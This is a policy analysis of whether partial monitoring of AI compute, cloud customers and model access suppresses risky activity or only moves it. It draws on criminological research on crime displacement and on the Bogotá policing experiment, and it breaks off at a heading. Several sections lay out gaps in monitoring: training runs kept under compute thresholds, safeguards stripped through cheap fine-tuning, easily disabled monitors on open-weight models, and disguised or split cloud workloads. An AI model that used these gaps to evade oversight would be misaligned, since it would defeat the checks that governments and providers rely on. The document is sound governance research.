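# Does partial monitoring of AI compute and model access displace risky activity or suppress it?

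## What is monitored and what displacement means

Governments and companies monitor very large artificial intelligence (AI) training runs, the customers of some cloud providers, the users of some models, and the actions of some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running software with little supervision. This monitoring is partial because it covers some routes to an activity and not others. A person blocked on a monitored route may stop, or may reach the same end by an unmonitored one. The second outcome is called displacement. Criminologists have studied it for more than thirty years, mostly by looking at where crime goes when police cover one street and not the next.

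On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence arm of the Israeli military, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Intelligence sources said the unit had gone to Microsoft because its own infrastructure could not hold the calls of a whole population (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). By July 2025, about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

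Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the company also promises not to open customers' files when it investigates suspected violations. Its reviewers therefore relied on business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, email and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25, the company announced that it had cut off specified subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

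There is little evidence of what the customer did next. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competing cloud. The Guardian's sources named Amazon Web Services, according to the excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*; neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Israeli outlets quoted military officials, who had an obvious interest in playing down the cutoff's effect, as saying that the unit had expected it, backed up the data and lost no operational capability.

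A refused customer can give up the project, keep a backup and wait, or move to another provider. All three look the same in Microsoft's records, because in each case activity on the subscriptions stops. Changing providers takes money, time and skill and carries risk, which together make up the switching cost. This is considerable for a customer moving thousands of terabytes, though a state has the resources to do it.

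### Compute and access to models

Compute is the processing power that AI systems run on. Developers need it both to train a model and to run it. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, or weights, from data. Running the model, also called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request or carry out a task. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, which cost so much to build that many AI developers rent capacity from a cloud provider. A few of the largest firms own their data centers or have exclusive partnerships with companies that do.

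Most people who use AI send requests to a trained model through its developer's service rather than renting chips, and the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, then adapt and run it without the developer's involvement.

A person may want raw computing power or a finished model, and may use either one on their own machines or on somebody else's. Nearly all monitoring covers the use of somebody else's machines, because it depends on an intermediary who has a contract with the user and keeps records. Where there is no intermediary, there is usually nobody to monitor the use.

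### Three kinds of partial monitoring

Compute thresholds attach legal duties to AI models based on the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators see mostly what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the UK and found that none had an independent technical means of verifying the reported figures or confirming that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Training runs below the threshold fall outside monitoring by design, as does much of what happens to a model after its release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that removing a model's safeguards through further training takes negligible compute, so the modifications that matter most for safety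 can fall far below any threshold.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a provider to establish who its customer is and sometimes what the service is for. A US executive order of October 2023 sought to make American cloud providers run these checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The provider already collects most of what a KYC scheme would use, because it has to send bills. It knows who pays, which chips the customer has, for how many hours and with what network connections. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could probably use such data to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a model, and to estimate how much compute the job used. It could not tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer had tested the model for a given danger, without inspecting the customer's code and files.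 There is some experimental support for the claim that providers can detect training. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power draw and network traffic to tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs. Those were cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

Cloud KYC does not cover hardware that a company owns and keeps on its own premises. In practice, it also misses projects spread over several providers, since each provider sees only its own share. Other countries are another gap, and Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on many governments adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with laxer oversight. Their proposal also deliberately exempts small customers, to spare them the burden and the loss of privacy.

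A behavioral monitor reviews what users ask of a model, or what an AI agent does with its tools, and flags or blocks some of it. The developer usually runs the monitor, since the requests already pass through its systems, but a company that uses agents may also run one on its own network. Whoever runs it sees much more than Microsoft allowed itself to see of Unit 8200. But the monitor covers only the service it is attached to, so it misses rival services, settings where nobody has connected the agent to a monitor, and open-weight models on private machines. Developers can publish monitoring tools alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

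That last gap is wider for some users than for others. Small open-weight models run on consumer hardware, but the largest take expertise to run and adapt. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), this concentrates their misuse risk among well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, so the concern is with highly motivated users. An unmonitored route that is open to everyone in principle may therefore be practical for rather few people.

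The three kinds of monitoring have different gaps. For example, if a small firm rents a few dozen chips to adapt an open-weight model, no threshold applies to it and no model developer sees its requests, but the cloud provider knows its name, bank details and hours of use.

### Six forms of displacement

The standard terms for displacement come from research on policing. *Defining Displacement*, a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing at Arizona State University, lists five things an offender can change in response to a prevention measure: place, time, target, method and type of offense. A change of person is often added as a sixth, when someone new takes the place of an offender who was arrested or discouraged. The guide calls this "replacement" instead, because the first offender has stopped. Replacement still matters when measuring the total amount of an activity, because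 the activity continues.

| Form | What changes | An invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the activity happens | A developer whom one cloud provider refuses rents chips in a country without identity checks |
| Time | When it happens | A user who hears of a month-long review of accounts holds off until it is over |
| Target | Whom or what it is aimed at | A fraudster whose messages in the name of banks trigger a monitor imitates delivery firms instead |
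| Method | How it is done | A user of a monitored service switches to an open-weight model at home |
| Type of offense | What is done | A user who cannot get help with malicious software turns to fake product reviews |
| Person | Who does it | A provider closes one reseller's account and another reseller takes over the customers |

Real cases mix these forms of displacement. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) describes how Chinese firms get Nvidia computing power under US export controls, either by renting it abroad or by buying cards that comply with the rules. Renting abroad is a change of place, while buying a permitted card instead of a restricted one is closer to a change of method. Downing reports that supply through both routes is now running short, so such shifts may not replace everything the original route supplied.

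Displacement in time is easy to overlook. *Consider geographical and temporal displacement*, also from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, singles out short crackdowns as vulnerable to it because offenders can wait them out. They can't wait out a permanent measure. The same reasoning suggests that people would be more likely to wait out a one-off audit of cloud customers than a standing identity check.

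### When displacement does good and when it does harm

Displacement does not always cancel the benefit of a measure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement benign when the displaced activity does less harm than the original. There may be less of it. For example, a measure that prevents 100 crimes in one area but leads to 50 more in another still prevents 50 overall. The displaced activity may also be less serious, or affect people better able to bear the harm. Displacement is malign when it makes things worse, for instance because offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

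Displacement would be benign if a user who lost access to a strong AI model made do with a weak one. The malign case that worries writers on AI policy is displacement that makes activity harder to see. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access to open-weight models and offer no supervised alternative, demand will move from places that someone can at least partly audit to informal channels and foreign providers with minimal oversight. On this view, monitored clouds with subsidized access would keep more users in sight, though not those determined to evade monitoring. Measuring only the volume of activity would miss this loss of visibility, because fifty projects that no one can see or stop may be worse than a hundred that a provider could have interrupted.

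The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is one-sided. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey establishes leakage, but it doesn't measure how much the same employees used such tools before the ban or would have used them without it. A ban that cut use by 90% could produce the same survey result as one that changed nothing.

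A measure can also reduce the unwanted activity on routes it does not cover, which is called a diffusion of benefits. Chip sales may offer an example. After a US rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips, sellers of Nvidia hardware reportedly told smaller cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). If such refusals prevent rentals that the rule does not cover, the rule has effects beyond its own coverage. That would not establish whether Chinese firms have less computing power overall. Regulators normally want suppression, which is a fall in total activity across watched and unwatched routes.

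### Why the watched route cannot settle the question

Suppose a cloud provider hosts 150 illicit jobs in a quarter, and another 40 run on unmonitored machines. The provider introduces identity checks, and its own count drops to 50. If the unmonitored count stays at 40, the total falls from 190 to 90 and the whole drop is suppression. If the unmonitored count rises to 90, half of the missing jobs have moved and the total is 140. If it rises to 140, the checks have suppressed nothing. If it falls to 30 because the checks also deterred people they didn't cover, that is a diffusion of benefits. The provider's own count falls from 150 to 50 in all four cases, so the provider can't tell from that count alone which one happened.

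A real provider doesn't have even those two figures, because it counts only the jobs it recognizes. Some customers may stay and make their work look ordinary, so the number of flags falls even though activity on the monitored route does not. A new monitor can also raise the count at first by detecting activity that was previously missed.

A comparison group is useful only if the measure doesn't affect it. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, crime falls by 25 on the weekend days that a measure covers and rises by 10 on Mondays and Fridays. An evaluator who used Mondays and Fridays as the comparison would credit the measure with preventing 35 crimes. But if the extra 10 crimes had moved there from the weekend, the net reduction would be only 15. The guide suggests using midweek days instead. Similarly, a cloud provider without identity checks is a poor comparison for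 one with them, because the refused customers may have gone there.

Police researchers have a large advantage in measuring displacement because victims on nearby streets still report crimes, whether or not there is a patrol. Evaluators can therefore compare the change in crime nearby with the change in the watched area, and the weighted displacement quotient is a standard way to do so. Even so, *The Evidence on Displacement*, another of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guides, acknowledges that published studies may undercount displacement because offenders may move to jurisdictions that yield no data, or to offenses that people seldom report. Measuring displacement is harder with AI because the monitoring log is often the only record of activity. Developers receive no usage figures from an open-weight model on a private machine. Researchers can turn to substitutes such as chip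 shipments, download numbers or reports from victims, but download numbers don't show what a model was used for, and victims can rarely tell which model, if any, the offender used.

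## Theory: when a blocked user moves and when one stops

Criminologists argued about displacement well before they had good data on it, and much of the argument was about motives. On the "hydraulic" view, people offend because of their character or upbringing, so when one opportunity closes, the pressure to offend remains and finds another outlet, like dammed water. Blocking opportunities would then change where and how people offend, but only changing the people themselves would reduce how much they offend.

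Hardly anyone has defended this view in print. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, looked for its advocates and found that recent statements of it came from supporters of prevention who set out to refute it. Some practitioners still give it as a reason not to bother with local measures. The view is roughly true of some users. An intelligence agency or a professional fraud ring may want its result so badly that no realistic obstacle will stop it. The disagreement is about how common such users are.

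In rational-choice theory, a person decides whether to offend by weighing the reward against the effort and the risk. In *Understanding crime displacement* (1987), Cornish and Clarke call the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime its "choice-structuring properties". Someone who loses one option will move to another only if it offers roughly the same benefits without much more trouble. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), Clarke and Weisburd give the example of Germany's motorcycle helmet laws, after which motorcycle thefts fell without any substantial shift to stealing cars or bicycles. They suggest that neither was a good substitute, since cars were generally more secure, bicycles were less useful as transport, and neither offered the thrill of a motorcycle.

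For minor offenses, finding an alternative is often not worth the trouble. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. It expects more movement from career criminals, people with an addiction to pay for, and anyone who is after money, since many different crimes yield money. Even these offenders need time to scout new places or learn new methods, so crime falls at least for a while.

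A third account focuses on places. A few streets in a city have a large share of its crime, year after year, which suggests that something about those streets matters as well as the people who offend there. An open-air drug market needs passing customers, a quick way out, and a spot that rival dealers won't defend as their turf. If the next street lacks these things, closing the market removes the crime. Routine-activity theory, a related school, similarly holds that crime depends on suitable targets and capable guardians as well as likely offenders. It predicts that crime falls when there are fewer targets and more guardians, even if the number of willing offenders stays the same.

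*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) puts the place-based account in economic terms. If extra policing of a few streets lowers total purposeful crime in a city, at least one of three things must be true: the profits of crime are concentrated in a few places, some offenders resist moving, or offending is very sensitive to the risk of arrest in a small number of areas. The argument excludes crimes without a sustained motive, such as a drunken brawl outside a bar, because stopping one at the time may prevent it altogether. In the paper's trial in Bogotá, property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, but violent crime did not.

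Each account fits some uses of AI better than others. The place-based account is somewhat plausible for the largest training runs, because few data centers are big enough for them. It is much less plausible for a person who wants a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, because many services and downloadable models can do that. A user who asks for a harassing picture in a moment of anger is more like the brawler than the burglar, and may give up after a refusal.

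### How a measure affects people it does not cover

Clarke and Weisburd coined the term "diffusion of benefits" for an effect that researchers had been reporting under half a dozen names, including "halo" and "free rider" effects. One of the two mechanisms they distinguish is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches. A bus company in the north of England fitted working cameras to two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras to three more, and vandalism and graffiti fell sharply across the whole fleet. Children knew about the cameras because one of the camera buses had toured local schools and cases of young vandals caught on film had been well publicized, but they didn't know which buses had them.

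Caller-ID, a device that shows the number of an incoming call, had a similar effect. When it became available in parts of New Jersey, annoying calls fell by about 20%, though only 1 or 2% of customers had bought one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that thefts and vandalism in a British university's parking lots fell from 138 to 65 in the year after security cameras arrived, and fell just as much in the one lot the cameras did not cover.

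Discouragement occurs when offenders conclude that the effort has become too great for the reward, even if their fear of arrest has not changed. Burglars on one British housing estate had been targeting the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell throughout the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter with cash in it. After post offices in London installed screens over their counters, there were fewer robberies of staff and customers whom the screens did not protect.

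These cases show that diffusion can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Clarke and Weisburd gathered them after the fact from studies not designed to measure diffusion, and a general fall in crime could explain some of them. When thefts fell at London Underground stations near those with new cameras, the original evaluation treated the drop as a coincidence, which it may have been. But if it was diffusion, using those stations as the comparison group would have made the cameras look less effective than they were.

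Deterrence of this kind probably fades sooner than discouragement, because it depends on a mistake that people can discover. Clarke and Weisburd cite drunk-driving crackdowns whose effect faded once drivers learned that the risk was smaller than they had thought. They also note that offenders often belong to large networks, through which such news could travel. Discouragement can rest on a correct judgment that the alternatives are poor, and it should then last as long as they stay poor. If a cloud provider's new identity checks also frighten customers away from its rivals, some of that effect should wear off once customers learn that the rivals have no such checks.

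Displacement also depends on what people already know. The criminologist John Eck used the term "familiarity decay" to describe how displacement becomes less likely as the alternative places, times, targets and methods become less familiar. Displaced crime should therefore turn up mostly near where it was before. For AI users, familiarity depends less on geography. A rival chatbot is familiar even if its servers are on another continent, because it works in much the same way. Users who have never installed and run a model on their own hardware may be much less likely to switch to one that requires it.

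### A model of switching

A simple example illustrates the rational-choice account. A watched service is free, and 100 people use it for some risky activity. The values they place on the activity are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an average of 50, so the total value is 100 × 50 = 5,000. The provider then blocks the activity. Users can move to an unwatched route, but it delivers only 60% of the value and has a switching cost of 30. A user who values the activity at *v* therefore gains 0.6*v* − 30 by moving. This is positive only when *v* is above 50, so 50 users move and 50 stop.

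Measured by the number of users, half of the activity has been displaced. Those who move had valued the activity at 75 on average and now get 60% of that, or 45 each. The total value obtained is therefore 2,250, which is 55% less than before. Switching costs take another 1,500 from the users' gains, but only the users bear those costs, while other people are affected by what the users manage to do.

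The rival theories correspond to extreme cases. If the unwatched route were free and just as good, all 100 users would move and the block would achieve nothing, as the hydraulic view predicts. If the route delivered 30% of the value or less, nobody would find it worth a cost of 30 and all the activity would stop, as the place-based account predicts when no other place is suitable.

Using value as a stand-in for harm assumes that a user who wants the activity twice as much also does twice the damage, which may be badly wrong. If every user did the same amount of harm on the watched service, and 60% as much on the unwatched route, 30% of the harm would remain after the block, compared with 45% in the proportional case. If the ten most motivated users do all the harm, 60% remains, because all ten move and the whole reduction comes from their having a worse tool. If the unwatched route is merely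 slower or more awkward and they get the same result in the end, the harm doesn't fall at all, although half of the users have stopped.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that harm from the largest open-weight models will come mainly from the most determined users. For such misuse, a fall in the number of users is weak evidence of improved safety. Other harm could come mostly from large numbers of people acting on a whim, in which case even a small obstacle to switching would prevent much of it.

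The switching cost may also fall once people start to move, as early users write guides, resellers appear, and somebody packages the software to run in one click. Suppose each person who moves lowers the cost for everyone else by 0.3. The first 50 bring it down from 30 to 15, which makes the move worthwhile for another 25. Those 25 lower it to 7.5, a dozen more follow, and the process continues until nearly all 100 have moved. If each person lowers the cost by only 0.12, movement stops at 62 or 63 people. A modest difference in how much each mover lowers the cost can therefore determine whether displacement by head count is partial or complete. An evaluation that stopped after the first wave would have found 50 movers in both cases.

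This feedback has less effect on the total value users obtain. That total rises from 2,250 after the first wave to 3,000 when all 100 users have moved at no cost, a limited increase because the latecomers never valued the activity much. The quality of the unwatched route matters more. If it improved until it delivered 90% of the value, with the cost still at 30, about 67 users would move and obtain 4,000 in total. A regulator who worries mainly about harm from the most motivated users should therefore track how good the unwatched alternatives are becoming, as well as how many people use them.

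The same arithmetic applies when users wrongly suspect that the unwatched route is watched too. If the suspicion deters them as much as an extra cost of 10 would, the break-even value rises from 50 to about 67 and only a third of them move. Strictly speaking, this is reduced displacement rather than a diffusion of benefits, because everyone in the example starts on the watched service.

### Measuring how much moved

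The weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) compares the change in crime near a watched area with the change inside it. Bowers and Johnson introduced it in 2003 to evaluate burglary prevention, and Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* later applied it to police patrols in Camden, New Jersey. It uses crime counts from three areas before (0) and after (1) the intervention. *A* is the watched area, *B* is a nearby area where displaced crime would most likely go, and *C* is a control area that tracks the general trend.

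WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose that crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the watched area, rise from 50 to 58 in the nearby area, and stay at 200 in the control area. The numerator is 58/200 − 50/200 = 0.04, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.2. The quotient is therefore −0.2, which means that a fifth of the reduction moved to the nearby area, because the watched area had 40 fewer crimes and the nearby area had 8 more.

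| Nearby area, from 50 to | WDQ | Both areas, from 150 to | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | +0.2 | 102 | Diffusion of benefits |
| 50 | 0 | 110 | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
| 58 | −0.2 | 118 | Some displacement, but a net gain |
| 90 | −1 | 150 | Displacement cancels the gain |
| 100 | −1.25 | 160 | Worse than doing nothing |

A quotient above 1 would mean that the nearby area had gained more than the watched one.

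A badly chosen control area can make almost complete displacement look like a small leak. Suppose the watched and nearby areas have the same counts as in the example above, but crime in the control area falls from 200 to 160. That implies crime would have fallen by a fifth everywhere without the measure, to 80 in the watched area and 40 in the nearby one. The measure is then estimated to have prevented 20 crimes in the watched area and added 18 in the nearby one, and the quotient drops from −0.2 to −0.9.

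The quotient also makes sense only if the measure reduced crime where it was applied. If crime rises in both areas relative to the control, the numerator and denominator are both positive, so the quotient is positive and looks like diffusion, just as it does when crime falls in both. Ratcliffe and Breen therefore also report the numerator and denominator separately.

Choosing the nearby area takes local knowledge. Mapping software can draw a ring of even width around the watched streets, but Ratcliffe and Breen warn that the ring may include areas across a river, a main road or a gang boundary, where the offenders would not go. Crimes there are unrelated to the measure, so counting them blurs the comparison. For AI services, the equivalent of the nearby area would be the routes a blocked user could adopt with little new money or skill. An analyst would have to identify those routes before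 counting anything.

A quotient near zero does not rule out displacement to somewhere nobody counted. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease on the hardest case, in which some burglars turn to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing, and each increase is lost in the normal variation in that crime's figures. Even total displacement would then be undetectable. Barnes accepts the point and concludes that defenders of prevention can never prove the hydraulic view false. But the lack of evidence for scattered displacement does not count in its favor, and the theories above give reasons to expect that many people will not bother to switch.

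The definition a researcher adopts can also make displacement look rare or universal. Barnes describes a study of burglars that counted a man as displaced only if he would normally commit another offense on the same day as the one he had to abandon. At the other extreme, some writers count anyone who ever offends again. Barnes also considers a "generational" form, in which young criminals rob shops because alarms made bank burglary impractical before they started. The difficulty is smaller for a regulator who wants to know about suppression, because the regulator can total what people do without working out what they would have done instead.

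### Announced and unpredictable monitoring

A regulator that can't watch everything has to decide whether to reveal what it watches. Publicity about protection can cause displacement. Clarke and Weisburd discuss hidden tracking devices that help police recover stolen cars. Owners like to advertise the device on the car, which protects them but helps thieves pick out the cars without one. If nobody could tell which cars had trackers, every theft would be riskier. Caller-ID worked this way because callers could not see who had it.

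Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, found that keeping monitoring secret is not always better than announcing it. The paper is mainly about whether teachers should tell students exactly what will be on a test, and it uses speeding as an analogy. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road. A driver gains 20 from each mile of speeding, and the fine is 100 for each mile of speeding on a watched stretch. If the police keep their position secret, the expected fine is 10 per mile, which is less than the gain, so drivers speed along the whole road. If the police announce where they are, drivers at least slow down for those 10 miles.

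If the fine rises to 300, the expected fine with hidden police is 30 per mile, and nobody speeds anywhere. If the police announced their position, drivers would speed on the other 90 miles. Secrecy therefore works when enforcement is enough to deter people even when spread thin. When it isn't, it is better to concentrate enforcement and announce where it is. Lazear applies the same logic to exams, recommending that students who find learning difficult be told the exact requirements and that the standard be kept vaguer for more able students.

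Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) independently developed a similar idea in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* and specified where displacement would undo it. In their example, half of a population of 100 would commit a crime unless certain of being caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police choose the 50 at random, each person has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 potential offenders go ahead. Suppose instead that half the population has brown eyes and half has blue, and the police announce that they will check only the brown-eyed people. The brown-eyed potential offenders stop, only the 25 blue-eyed ones go ahead, and the crime rate falls from 50% to 25%.

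In the general model, a person offends when the benefit is greater than the chance of a check multiplied by the penalty. Whether a crackdown works better than even coverage depends on how benefits are distributed across the population. A crackdown works better when a little extra checking deters few people and a lot deters many, as in the example. If the first checks deter the most people and later ones deter fewer and fewer, the police should check everyone at the same rate. When a crackdown is the better choice, two levels of checking are normally enough.

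The example works because people can't change their eye color. If everyone had free tinted contact lenses, all 50 offenders would have blue eyes and the crime rate would return to a half, so the crackdown would have no effect. A crackdown can also do worse than even coverage. If the 50 potential offenders would give up at a 40% chance of a check, random checks would deter all of them, while the announced crackdown would leave 25 offending if lenses were unavailable and 50 if they were available.

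A compute threshold is a kind of announced crackdown, because the law states which training runs carry duties. It should work well on a developer who needs an enormous run to get the desired model, since that developer can't easily shrink the run. It should do less to restrain anyone who can get a good enough result with a run just under the line. Accounts with a model provider are easier to change. If users can easily open another account or go to another service, theory favors keeping them unsure of what is watched, provided that the overall risk of being caught is large enough to deter them.

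Keeping people unsure still requires that they know monitoring exists. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed publicizing police crackdowns in advance and moving them around at random, so that offenders would never be certain of the current risk and might overestimate it to be safe. Eeckhout and colleagues object to explanations of crackdowns that depend on offenders systematically misjudging the risk, and in their own account crackdowns deter people who know the odds exactly. The two approaches can be combined. Eeckhout and colleagues analyzed speeding data from a Belgian province where the police announced which section of highway they would check and during which six hours, but hid the radar machine. Drivers therefore had reason to slow down along the whole section instead of braking only at the machine.

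## Field trials and reviews of policing that watched only some places

The theories allow for anything from no displacement to complete displacement, so only evidence can show how much is typical. Most of the evidence comes from policing and crime prevention, where many measures have covered some streets, shops or housing estates and not others. Most reviews of these measures conclude that displacement is limited. The largest experiment, in Bogotá, suggests that crime may well have moved, though its results are less certain than some summaries imply.

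### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, gathered evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make a crime harder or riskier to commit at the place where it happens. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes the procedure. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some test of displacement or diffusion, for a total of 574 tests. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the tests and of diffusion in 27%.

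A count of this kind doesn't distinguish small rises nearby from large ones, and it can include rises unrelated to the measure. Only 13 of the evaluations had the data needed to calculate a weighted displacement quotient. When crime moved in those cases, the amount displaced was, on average, smaller than the amount prevented.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a breakdown of 572 of the tests:

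| What might have changed | Tests | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The totals are nearly tied because they combine two different patterns. Almost half of the tests looked at whether crime moved to another place, the only form in which diffusion was more common than displacement. In the other 300 tests, reviewers found displacement 84 times (28%) and diffusion 52 times (17%). The usual conclusion that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement therefore holds for crime that might move nearby. For offenders who might change their method, target, timing or type of crime, the same data suggest that displacement is more likely. Each of these changes was tested less often, though, and the tests may come mostly from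 studies that had a particular reason to look for them.

Later reviews estimated the size of the effects and concentrated on policing. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, pooled 16 studies of police work in particular areas and estimated that, on balance, crime fell both in the policed areas and in their surroundings. 3ie, which grades research on development policy, rated its confidence in this review as low. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covered 43 non-randomized studies of measures in larger areas. In a meta-analysis of 20 of these, crime fell where the measures applied and did not change significantly nearby.

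*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of police who concentrated on the few small places with the most crime. Of the 78 tests in its 65 studies, 62 showed notable reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and in the 27 randomized studies it was smaller but still statistically significant. Where evaluators had measured the surrounding areas, the benefits were more likely to spread there than crime was to move there. The reviews in this section share some of their studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent findings would be.

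A review by CREST, a British center for research on security threats, seems to contradict them. It covered papers published up to March 2021 and found some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that had looked for it, or 55%. But this figure counts every study that found any displacement, and a study that runs six tests has six chances to find some. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that had measured it. That proportion is suspiciously high, and one possible reason is that evaluators tend to mention diffusion when they have found some.

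Blattman and colleagues, who ran the Bogotá experiment, doubt that this literature is as precise as it looks. The median hot spots study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Yet in an earlier version of the review by Braga and colleagues, eight of the 13 estimates of effects nearby had p-values below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than once in a thousand times. The Bogotá experiment never reached such precision, though it was many times bigger. Few of the small studies had adjusted for the tendency of crime on neighboring streets to rise and fall together, and without that adjustment an estimate looks more certain than it is. The average across studies may therefore point to diffusion and still be compatible with a good deal of displacement.

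### The Bogotá experiment

In 2016 a new mayor of Bogotá wanted more police and better city services on the streets with the most crime, and researchers worked with the city to assign them by lottery. They chose 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. Of these, 756 received extra patrols and 201 received extra services, such as street-light repairs and rubbish collection. Both counts include the 75 segments that received patrols and services. The other 1,037 segments received neither.

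The experiment lasted eight months. Streets without extra patrols had about 92 minutes of police time a day, and streets with extra patrols had 77 minutes more. Officers went about their normal duties, checking identity cards, frisking people and talking to residents. The city hired no additional police, but each patrol area had about 130 street segments, so the other streets lost only about a minute a day each. Arrests did not rise, so any fall in crime would have come from deterring offenders or moving them rather than from locking them up. The services were delivered less consistently than the patrols. Contractors cleaned only 74 of the 123 streets that needed it, and residents hardly noticed a difference.

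To look for displacement, the researchers grouped the remaining streets by distance from the nearest treated street: less than 250 meters, 250 to 500 meters, or farther. They had planned to merge the two outer groups if crime did not differ significantly between them. It did not, so displacement would appear as higher crime within 250 meters of a treated street than farther away. Police had crime records for all 136,984 street segments in the city, so the researchers could also study almost 78,000 nearby segments that had not been in the lottery.

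Streets in the crowded center have so many neighbors in the experiment that almost any draw of the lottery would put them close to a treated street, and some may have more crime for other reasons, so a simple comparison of the groups would have been misleading. The researchers gave extra weight to streets that had landed in an unlikely group for their location, and reran the lottery many times on a computer to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Without these corrections, displacement would have looked much larger and highly significant.

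In the published version, Blattman and colleagues report no meaningful or statistically significant reduction in crime. Their estimates suggest that treated streets improved modestly while crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. They can rule out a fall of more than 2% in the city's total crime. The only large reduction was on the 75 streets that received both measures, where reported crime fell by 45.6%, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary from a center for research on crime policy. This group was small and by chance had more crime than the others to begin with.

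A draft from January 2019 gives estimates by type of crime. Some figures changed between drafts, so they are best read as approximate:

| Reported crimes over eight months | Estimated citywide change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −176 to +56 |

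All four intervals include zero. The central estimate for all crime is a rise of about 2%, but a fall of similar size would also fit the data. The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime is a little stronger, since chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

According to the draft, the two measures prevented about 101 crimes on the treated streets and added about 914 nearby. Displacement alone cannot explain the estimated rise, because offenders would have had to commit about nine crimes nearby for each one they gave up. More probably, the measures prevented more crimes on the treated streets than estimated, or added fewer nearby. The estimate for patrols is an average of 0.017 extra crimes per nearby street, multiplied by 52,095 streets, so a tiny error in the average changes the total by hundreds of crimes.

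However, displacement could be widespread but too small to detect on any one street. Santiago Tobón, one of the experimenters, gives a hypothetical example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. A city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each, and police cover half of them, where crime drops to zero. If each of those 50 has 20 neighboring streets and its ten crimes spread evenly among them, every neighbor gains half a crime, which a statistical test could easily miss. An evaluator would report a great success and no significant displacement, although all 500 crimes had moved to neighboring streets.

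J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomized trials, concludes that most crime appears to have moved to nearby streets. The confidence intervals are too wide to justify that much certainty. The experiment is good evidence that the measures did not greatly reduce crime in the city, but much weaker evidence about how much crime moved.

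### Medellín
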